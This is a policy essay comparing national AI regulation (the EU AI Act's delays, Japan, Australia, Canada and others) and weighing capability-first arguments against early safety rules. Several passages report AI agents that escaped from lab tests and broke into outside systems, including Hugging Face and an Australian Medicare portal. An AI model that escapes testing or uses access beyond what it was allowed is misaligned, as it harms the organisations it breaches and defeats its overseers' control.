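| High-risk systems, stand-alone | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
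| Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Not in the original | December 2, 2026 |

Lawmakers gave their reasons for the delay in the text of the regulation (Council of the EU, 2026). The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. Starting on time would have raised costs too much. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the burden had turned out "heavier than expected". Politicians also had growth in mind. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister speaking for the Council presidency, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the site of the EU's diplomatic service.

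There were real practical reasons for the postponement. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes delays in both the standards and the choice of authorities. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, though they were due to do so the previous August. A small firm can hardly pass an assessment when nobody has written the standard or appointed the assessors. But governments missed their own deadlines, then cited the delay as grounds for postponing everyone else's duties. That's a bad precedent, because a government that dislikes a rule can help postpone it by not appointing anyone.

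The Commission proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and compliance tools were ready, with the later dates as a backstop. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Parliament and the Council both rejected this trigger and chose fixed dates. This gave companies certainty, but the public lost the chance of an earlier start, since the legislators in effect turned the Commission's latest possible dates into the only ones. However, the duties now take effect without anybody having to certify anything, and opponents would need another law to stop them, though they have just won one such law.

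Postponement also exempts more systems. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities are the exception and have a separate deadline. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged. The 16 extra months give other companies time to do the same, and employers will have built their recruitment around some of those tools by the time anyone inspects a newer one.

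The omnibus also tightened some rules, adding the two bans listed last in the table and making more AI products subject to central supervision. It took machinery out of the Act's direct scope, on condition that the Commission write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

The EU kept to its timetable for frontier models. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand information or access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market (European Commission, *The Commissions’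 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Officials prefer to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use these powers if those fail.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

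The case may fail because the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have doubted this, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the Act's reach as an open question. The Act may therefore not cover a model that escapes before release, even though the EU legislated early and listed "loss of control" as a risk.

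The enforcers are also short of people and information. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face from a company blog post.

### Japan: promotion without penalties

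Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025. Under the law, the government must promote AI research and use, the prime minister chairs a new headquarters, and companies should cooperate. Officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the law contains no fines, so it does not count as a safety rule.

Japan's urgency to promote AI came from "the economic and social cost of AI going unused", says Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo, who reviewed the policy with Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University for the journal *Risk Sciences*. KeAi Publishing's summary of their findings, *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, describes a country with too few nurses, farmers and builders, and with old computer systems whose engineers are about to retire. Few people and firms used AI compared with other rich countries. In the team's surveys, Japanese respondents scored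 among the highest on tests of AI knowledge but had the least confidence in their own understanding.

Wang and Yokoyama think promotion could work in Japan because ministries there have long steered companies with non-binding recommendations, which companies that care about their reputation tend to follow. A voluntary guideline may therefore restrain a firm more in Tokyo than in California. This is a reason for other governments to be careful about copying the model, since passing the same statute would not give them Japan's habit of following such recommendations.

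Since the law passed, personal use of generative AI has risen sharply, and the share of firms trying it has approached international levels. Use was rising nearly everywhere, so it's hard to know how much the law contributed. The gap in deployment between large and small firms has not narrowed. Promotion makes it cheaper to try AI but does not give a small firm the capital or technicians to replace its systems. The government seems to agree, since its second Basic Plan, adopted in July 2026, aims at how organisations make decisions and arrange work.

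The review is more concerned about safety. It warns that voluntary compliance is weak protection against rare events with large effects, and that a statute built around promotion could make it harder to add regulation later. This is the entrenchment problem applied to a law instead of a technology. The government revises its Basic Plan every year, and this practice continued after a change of prime minister. These revisions can change how ministries spend money and what they recommend, but Japan would still need a new law to fine a company.

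### Australia: a retreat and a breach

Australia came closer than Japan to binding rules before backing away. In September 2024, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. It published a similar voluntary standard the same day so that companies could prepare.

In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the proposed AI guardrails until officials had checked for gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan, released that December, dropped the guardrails as a separate scheme. Ministers would rely on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to watch for risks and advise. The plan sought to attract data centres and encouraged businesses to adopt AI. It did not specify what findings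 would lead the government to revive the guardrails.

The country's online safety regulator used the Online Safety Act, passed before ChatGPT existed, to register industry codes that cover AI companion chatbots. Since March 2026, companies have had to keep these chatbots from giving children sexual content or encouraging self-harm, or face large fines. This supports the government's view that a capable regulator with a broad statute can deal with a new product.

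In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Less than a year after deciding it could manage without tougher rules, his government is now planning them.

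The guardrails might not have prevented the breach. They were aimed mainly at people who build or use AI for risky purposes in Australia, and it is unclear how far they would have applied to an agent run by an American laboratory. The three months of silence would have been easier to prevent. A duty to report serious incidents, like the one California already imposes on large developers, would have given officials a chance to look for other damage while the evidence was fresh, with very little burden on honest companies.

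### South Korea, Britain, Canada, India and Israel

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It combines support for the industry with duties to label generated content, manage the risks of "high-impact" AI and assess the safety of the largest models. The government then promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer. Officials can also order a company to fix a violation, which probably matters more to a large firm.

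In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. The government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July but gave no date. In January 2025 it accepted a plan to increase public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030, but it did not introduce a bill containing the promised rules that year. Its AI Security Institute has the expertise to test models, but developers give it access voluntarily.

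Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill introduced in 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems, but it lapsed when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, suspended parliament in January 2025. His successor, Mark Carney, launched a strategy called "AI for All" in June 2026. Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) reports that it aims to raise adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034, create 250,000 jobs within five years and build a public supercomputer. Aldane's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) notes that the strategy emphasizes public trust. Canada plans to try to earn that trust through training and public investment, but people who distrust a technology often want to know who is liable when it fails.

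In AI governance guidelines published in November 2025, the Indian government favored innovation over restraint and said India did not yet need a separate AI law. But within months it amended its internet rules to require labels on synthetic media and much faster removal of illegal content. Platforms that ignore these duties can lose their protection from liability for what users post. India kept its general policy of waiting while moving quickly on deepfakes, which voters and film stars had complained about loudly.

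According to i24NEWS, Israel is relying on light regulation and heavy investment while the United States and China tighten their controls. Israeli regulators handle AI sector by sector, mostly through guidance.

### Who really puts capability first

Canada is the clearest case of putting capability first. Its government has set a numerical target and a deadline for AI adoption, and has let its only AI safety bill die. Britain is nearly as clear a case for frontier models, because binding duties need a vote that ministers have been slow to hold. Israel and Japan are harder to classify because neither government has promised special rules for AI later. They may be deferring such rules, or they may have decided to rely on general law. Australia put capability first in December 2025 and still does in practice, because its plan for tougher rules is not binding.

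China and South Korea both describe AI as a race they mean to win, but companies in both countries already have legal duties. The gap between rhetoric and rules is largest in China, where a regulator can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes an assessment. India is moving toward such duties by addressing one harm at a time.

The EU is known for putting rules first, and it has done so for frontier models and banned uses. In other fields, companies are already selling AI, but the main duties take effect in about a year for hiring and lending and in about 20 months for medical devices. For now, a job applicant rejected by software in Paris has to rely mostly on privacy and discrimination law, as does one in Vancouver.

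## What is the case for building capability first?

Ministers who put capability targets ahead of safety rules usually cite economic growth or China. Scholars and think tanks have made a fuller case, with five arguments that don't depend on one another.

Many supporters start from permissionless innovation, which R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* defines as the idea that society thrives when innovators don't need prior approval to create. Adam Thierer, who champions the idea at R Street, contrasts it with the precautionary principle, or "mother, may I" approach, under which governments regulate a possible risk before it appears. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat", and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. That exception could be broad,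 because people who want safety rules for frontier models think hacking and biological weapons are such threats. Much of the dispute is therefore about who has to prove that a threat is concrete and near-term.

### Rules that guess at the harm

Anyone who writes rules for a technology before people use it has to guess which uses will be harmful. Nabil (2025) makes this argument against the EU's AI Act in *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, a taxpayers' group's submission to the White House. The Act lists high-risk uses, and Nabil argues that such a list reflects the technology of its time. Five years earlier, hardly anyone could have predicted how fast chatbots would spread.

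The drafting of the Act partly supports Nabil. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law that sorted AI systems by the use their makers intended. It classed software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, but not spam filters. A general-purpose model can do both jobs and thousands of others, so it had no obvious place in the scheme. National governments began drafting clauses on such systems late that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following June the European Parliament added duties for the models that chatbots run on. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

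The first draft of the EU's AI law missed the most important development in the field. Lawmakers added a chapter to cover it before any of the law's obligations applied, and the EU has kept that chapter on schedule. It postponed the older rules for listed uses mainly because the standards and supervisors weren't ready, and no one had to show that the list named the wrong uses.

Nabil also thinks the list is too broad. He objects that online language tests are subject to the same duties as medical diagnosis, and that software for spotting cosmetic damage at a nuclear plant counts as critical infrastructure. The second example doesn't fit the final Act, which covers AI in infrastructure only when it serves as a safety component. The first objection is fairer, though a wrong mark on a language test can keep an applicant out of university.

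Compute thresholds are a better example of a rule that becomes outdated. Under the AI Act, the heaviest duties on general-purpose models presumptively apply once training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Biden's repealed order used 10^26. Legislators like these numbers because a developer knows its own total before release and few companies can afford to reach it. But engineers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less compute. Suppose the operations needed for a given ability halve every year. Three years from now, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^25 operations by using 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of the European threshold, and escape the presumption.

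The real rate is uncertain, but costs have fallen quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article critical of capability-first thinking, reports that matching the performance of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. Some of that saving came from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations. Newer models also improve by reasoning for longer when they answer, which a count of training operations leaves out.

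The AI Act allows for some of this. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, and it can apply the heavier duties to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. That seems the right response to ignorance, and it doesn't require delaying safety rules.

Waiting has no natural end. Lawmakers who started writing rules in 2023 would have known about chatbots, but few would have thought to cover agents that break out of a company's own tests. Nabil prefers the British approach, in which existing regulators apply broad principles and a central unit watches for new risks. Britain published its principles in 2023 and still has no binding rules for frontier models.

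### Rules that stay and protect large firms

Compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If the paperwork for a rule costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 40% for a start-up with $5 million. In testimony to Congress, Thierer (2025) quoted Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, as saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". Once a rule keeps competitors out, large companies have a reason to defend it, which makes it harder to repeal.

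Abiri thinks good regulation often helps innovators, but he concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, burdened banks. The law raised their costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

A legislature can avoid most of the advantage that safety rules give incumbents by exempting small firms. California's frontier law and the House draft both impose their main duties only on the largest developers, so the incumbency argument barely applies to them. The argument is stronger against state laws on discrimination by AI, which cover many more businesses. Exemptions also carry a risk, since a small company can build a dangerous model too.

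The largest developers don't behave as though early rules protect them from competition. Abiri quotes OpenAI's complaint to the White House about "burdensome compliance requirements" in the states, and Google's request for Congress to override state laws on frontier models. The companies may prefer one federal rule that they can help write, but they would have less reason to lobby against state rules if they expected those rules to shut out their rivals.

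Early rules can be hard to repeal, but AI rules have so far been much easier to repeal or delay. The American ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals, passed in 1958, has outlasted the assumption behind it. Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996, but the rest of the ban is still in force. In contrast, Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI, Colorado's legislators delayed their AI law before any company had to comply, and the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems just before they were due to take effect.

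Temporary bans on rules, by contrast, have lasted well past their original end dates. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, asked Congress to block certain new AI rules temporarily so that officials could find out which problems deserve regulation. He offered two precedents. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing some taxes on internet access and online trade for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. In 2004 it restricted federal safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft until 2012. That restriction now runs to 2028, 24 years after it began, which suggests that a moratorium, like a rule, gains defenders over time.

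*The smart second mover*, an essay on European strategy co-written by Saa-Requejo, proposes sunset clauses, under which a rule would expire unless someone demonstrated harm. This would remove useless rules but also threaten effective ones. If a rule prevents accidents, its supporters will have few recent accidents to cite when it comes up for renewal.

### The cost of delay

A safety rule that delays a useful product also hurts people. If a diagnostic tool would save 1,000 lives a year and approval takes two years, 2,000 people die who would have been saved, and the review has to prevent at least that many deaths to be justified. Officials have little incentive to make this calculation, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous product but rarely for deaths that happen while a good one awaits approval.

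Thierer (2024) told Congress that AI could raise growth and productivity and improve people's health, and that burdensome new rules could hinder this. The loss is hard to estimate for AI because nobody knows which products a rule will delay, or for how long. Delays are easier to measure for medicines. Abiri reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before reforms that began in 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees that pay for reviewers. The median later fell to about 9.9 months. Patients before the reforms therefore waited almost a year and a half longer than they would have under the faster process, and some presumably died during that time.

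Both sides can use those figures. They show that slow approval does harm, but also that the FDA removed most of the delay while still requiring companies to prove a drug safe and effective first. Delay can also save people. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence on thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The FDA first approved the drug in 1998, for a complication of leprosy and under strict controls.

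Some safety rules delay products much more than others. Requiring approval before sale can delay a product for months. Requiring companies to report serious incidents causes no delay, and California's requirement that they publish a safety framework causes very little. The argument about delay is therefore strong against a general licensing scheme but weak against most of the frontier AI rules that American legislators have passed.

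*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) adds that strict regulation now would mostly shut down good uses, such as scientific research, while malicious ones continued. That is plausible for crime, since criminals ignore rules. But the companies whose agents broke into other people's systems in 2026 were established developers running tests, and they would probably have obeyed a rule about how to run those tests.

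### Existing law and slow adoption

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an influential essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They think that AI will change the world as electricity did, but that people can govern it as they have governed other powerful technologies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the steps in their account. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and then organisations, laws and habits change around them. The later steps are slow, so the full effects take decades even if the models improve quickly.

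That September, the two restated the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with some evidence on adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Use has grown since then, but the general point holds because a hospital can buy a tool in a week and take years to reorganise its wards around it.

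Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should worry less about how fast developers improve their models and more about deployment, because benefits and risks arise when people use AI. They recommend resilience, meaning the ability to react quickly to unforeseen harms. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct.

The hacking incidents of 2026 are a problem for this view because several of the agents did their damage during tests, before any customer had deployed them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that connecting an agent to the internet is a kind of deployment, but then a rule about deployment has to apply inside the laboratory. Slow adoption also gives less protection against attackers than against accidents, because a criminal gang needs only one person who knows how to use AI, while a hospital has to retrain its staff to benefit from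 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026 and found a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points a year or so earlier. A tie doesn't refute the prediction, but the trend is going against it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Self-improvement is less remote than when they wrote, because AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

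If most harms arrive slowly, existing law may be able to handle them. Thierer lists rules against unfair and deceptive business practices, civil rights laws, product recalls and lawsuits for damages. He also cites the Massachusetts attorney general, who announced in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws also apply to AI.

General law works best when victims know who hurt them and how. A patient injured by a faulty device can sue its maker, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Without a duty to disclose it, even a strong discrimination law doesn't help much. Some supporters of building capability first would also weaken the general law that other supporters rely on. Saa-Requejo suggests dropping Europeans' right to refuse decisions made by software alone. He would also drop strict liability for AI products,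 which spares victims from having to prove that the maker was careless. If a government puts off special rules on the ground that people can sue, it should at least preserve their ability to do so.

### The race with China

The last argument is that the leading country sets the standards, so a country that slows down loses both sales and influence over safety. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), American AI exports make the American lead more durable and tie other countries to systems that "embed U.S. governance standards". The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* describes the race as a contest over "whose policies and values will shape global norms".

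The case for building capability first can also persuade people who worry about AI, because if the most careful country falls behind, its care may protect no one. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first makes a country safer on balance. He rejects all three claims. In the mutual deregulation his title refers to, each country points to the other's speed as a reason to drop its own rules, so both can end up less safe and neither any further ahead.

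Abiri's evidence on whether leads last is fairly good. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American companies raised about twelve times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024 and the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. However, votes on everyday questions are a poor guide to who leads in hacking or research, and the best Chinese open models are still some months behind.

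Abiri argues that because the lead is short, sacrificing safety for it is pointless. An official in Washington might conclude the opposite, that even a brief delay could lose so small a lead. So it matters how much delay safety rules cause, and Abiri's evidence on this is mixed. He cites an IBM report that data standards cut the time it took to clear data for use by more than half, but IBM chose those standards for itself. He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted regulatory clarity. He presents it as early evidence on AI regulation, but it asked about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. He also reports that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to wait about six months to release its chatbot while regulators assessed it. He uses the case to show that China has binding rules too, but six months is about as long as the leads he considers too short to be worth much.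 According to Abiri, Chinese regulators later cleared most leading models within weeks, once they had standardised the paperwork.

Thierer blames heavy regulation for Europe's weak digital sector. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who puts more weight on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets. Saa-Requejo wants much less regulation than Bradford does, but he also points to energy prices two to three times those in America. Europe's example is therefore weak evidence of how much a narrow safety rule would hold back the United States.

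The claim that the leader sets the standards looks weaker still. The EU does not lead in frontier models, yet its officials can demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic and fine them, because both companies want European customers. Market size can give a government as much influence as the quality of its models. And the United States has no federal safety rule for frontier models, so it is unclear which governance standards its exports would embed, other than California's or the companies' own.

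Being first has some security value. If an American developer builds a model that is unusually good at hacking, it can let hospitals and power companies use the model to fix their software before others catch up, as Trump's June order invites it to do. A hostile state that built such a model first would not give them that chance. But American AI agents also broke into systems at home and in Australia, so a lead without good controls endangers the leader and its allies. The early access in the June order lasts at most 30 days, and safety steps of that length fit within a lead of several months. This suggests that a country can adopt some binding rules without losing its lead.

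### Rules later, or none

Supporters of building capability first disagree widely about safety rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) describes a moratorium on state rules as a way to give Congress time to write a national framework. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono supports "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). Others want specific duties imposed now.

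| Supporter | Would accept now | Would put off or reject |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Federal oversight of frontier safety; possibly transparency duties | State rules on frontier models |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Mandatory information-sharing by the top laboratories | Sweeping rules like the AI Act |
| Nabil | Principles set by Congress and applied by existing regulators | One comprehensive AI law |
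| Saa-Requejo | Rules that let customers switch AI providers | Most approval before sale |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Laws on present harms | Laws against a hypothetical superintelligence |

The entry for Narayanan and Kapoor follows the legal review site Jotwell, which notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on harms such as deepfakes. In the most surprising entry, Saa-Requejo calls for early competition rules because governments waited too long to act on social media, and by then users couldn't leave without losing touch with friends and giving up their data. He doesn't explain why this argument about entrenchment should apply to competition but not to safety.

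The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* comes closer to a hands-off position. It says that Congress should neither stifle AI nor pay businesses to adopt it. Along with the rules, a government that followed this advice would give up adoption subsidies, which are usually part of a capability-first strategy. Most governments that quote the free-market case for fewer rules keep these subsidies.

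## What is the case for setting rules early?

Supporters of early safety rules worry about subsidies for AI because a technology becomes harder to change as people put more money into it. They fear that a government that builds AI before setting rules will be unable to regulate it later. Their case rests partly on research into how societies get stuck with old choices.

### How a technology becomes entrenched

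*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example of lock-in, in which an early design persists after better ones are available. A typewriter company settled on the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s. Typists learned it, offices bought machines their typists could use, and schools taught the layout that offices had. David argued that QWERTY survived for these reasons and not because it was the best layout.

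*Path dependence*, an article on economic history, lists David's three conditions for this outcome. The parts of a system must work together, a shared technique brings growing returns as more people use it, and people can't easily reverse their investments. Railways meet all three. New lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when engineers preferred another, and no company wanted to change its gauge unless its neighbours did too.

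The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance can decide which of two competing technologies takes over a market. Suppose half of hospitals get $10,000 more value from AI system A than from system B, and the other half get $10,000 more from B. Each earlier buyer adds $1,000 to a system's value, because more nurses already know how to use it. Hospitals buy one at a time in random order. Once A leads by more than ten buyers, even the hospitals better suited to B get more value from A, so everyone buys A from then on, even if B would have improved faster with the same number of users.

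*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* explains that people stay with an established system unless the present value of the gain from leaving exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose switching costs each hospital $100,000, and each would gain $30,000 a year if all hospitals switched together but only $5,000 if it switched alone. At a 10% discount rate, those gains are worth $300,000 and $50,000 today, so every hospital would benefit from a joint switch, but none will go first. A government could solve this by making them all switch on the same day, which is one reason late rules can still work. But each additional hospital that adopts the old system before then adds $100,000 to the total cost of switching.

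Economists disagree about how often lock-in keeps a clearly worse technology in use. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for QWERTY's main rival, the Dvorak keyboard, was poor. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that the policy implications were subtler than his critics assumed. Switching costs are real whichever keyboard is better, but a government can't tell from them which technology to favour.

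Pierson argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics makes lock-in more likely. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists his four reasons. Political change requires many people to act together. Dense layers of institutions constrain what anyone can do. Groups that hold political authority can use it to gain more power. And politics is so complex and opaque that people struggle to tell which policy caused which result.

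AI is already going through these stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that developers have announced plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. Investors can't get most of that money back if a rule makes a data centre less useful, so they have a strong reason to oppose the rule. At the start of 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and more than a billion people now use AI. Hospitals, banks and schools run applications built on a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese. Their programmers write software to fit a particular model's interface, and that interface then becomes a technical standard that other products have to match.

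Industry lobbies grow as investment in a technology grows. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that a technology's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across the public. A company knows exactly what a new rule would cost it, but few people know that the rule would have spared them an injury. In May 2026, a night of lobbying by technology leaders stopped Trump from signing even an order for voluntary testing as planned.

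Officials also become committed to the targets they announce. A Canadian minister who has promised 60% AI adoption by 2034 will hesitate to support a rule that might keep adoption at 50%. Capability targets therefore create opponents of safety rules inside the government, in addition to those in industry.

Setting rules early matters more for some rules than for others. Developers replace their models every few months, so they have regular chances to add a safety measure, and they can start reporting incidents without moving their data centres. It would be much harder to make hospitals stop using a model after they had reorganised their wards around it.

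### Harm that nobody can undo

People who favour waiting expect to learn from mistakes, and in aviation this worked. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* reports that an airline passenger's chance of a fatal crash per departure was 1 in 25,000 in the United States and Canada in 1959, and more recently 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU. The paper credits safety regulation, though better engines and navigation surely helped too. Investigators could learn from each crash because the rest of the industry survived it and had time to fix the other aircraft.

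Rules made later can't undo some mistakes. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. If researchers later discover that the model helps novices make biological weapons, nobody can recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that kind of help through testing.

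A good safety record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. Even if each launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

The risk of irreversible harm supports an early rule mainly where a single failure could do far more damage than the rule would, and where nobody could contain the failure once it began. Irreversibility alone is not enough, because rules can also lead to irreversible harm, as when patients die while a useful diagnostic tool awaits approval. Publishing the weights of a highly capable model could meet both conditions. A faulty hiring tool probably doesn't, although it can do lasting damage to the people it rejects.

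### When delay multiplies

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that in tightly connected systems, losses from delay often multiply while losses from early action only add up. They compare AI to a pandemic. Border closures work best at the start, when officials know least about the disease, and may achieve little by the time officials know more. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves.

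Suppose a fault in a widely used AI system has done $1 million of damage so far, and the total doubles every week as the fault spreads. Controls that would prevent any further damage cost $10 million a week. The table compares the damage with the cost of the controls, in millions of dollars.

| Weeks | Total damage without controls | Same, if the fault has only a 1-in-10 chance of spreading | Total cost of controls |
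|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.6 | 40 |
| 6 | 64 | 6.4 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 25.6 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102.4 | 100 |

If the fault is certain to spread, waiting becomes the more expensive choice in week six. If it has a one-in-ten chance, that happens in week ten. A danger that is ten times less likely therefore justifies only about four more weeks of waiting. (The third column leaves out the small damage from a fault that doesn't spread.)

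The result depends on the doubling. If the fault can't spread beyond one hospital and can do at most $15 million of damage, two weeks of controls already cost more than they could save. Kolt and colleagues accept this and expect less severe risks from AI in closed settings. They worry about cases like power grids, where a power cut can take down the internet and so cause more power cuts. Similarly, a defect in one AI model can reach every product built on it. Bengio and colleagues add that models from different developers can share weaknesses, so a hospital that uses two suppliers may be less protected than it thinks.

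Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete information. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, without waiting for the final results.

The costs of early rules can multiply too. A rule that cuts annual economic growth by a tenth of a percentage point leaves the economy about 3% smaller after thirty years. Kolt and colleagues say only that early costs are "often" additive, and they leave it to future research to work out how connected particular AI systems are. Their argument is most convincing for emergency powers over a model that many banks and hospitals share, and it gives little reason to regulate a product like an AI chess coach.

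### Who holds the evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for regulators. If regulators act on limited evidence, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. In July 2026 the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warned that once the evidence is clear, "it may be too late to act on it".

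The evidence dilemma is close to Collingridge's, but he described harms that nobody could yet foresee, whereas some of the evidence about AI already exists in companies' files. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up and how their models performed in internal tests. They also have stronger models than the public can use. Outsiders often learn about problems late. Australia's government, for example, did not hear about the Medicare breach for three months.

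Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell think this undermines many calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill in 2024, he said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers took a more careful position that year, asking for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues reply that if the standard is too high, governments will never get the evidence, because companies have little reason to produce it.

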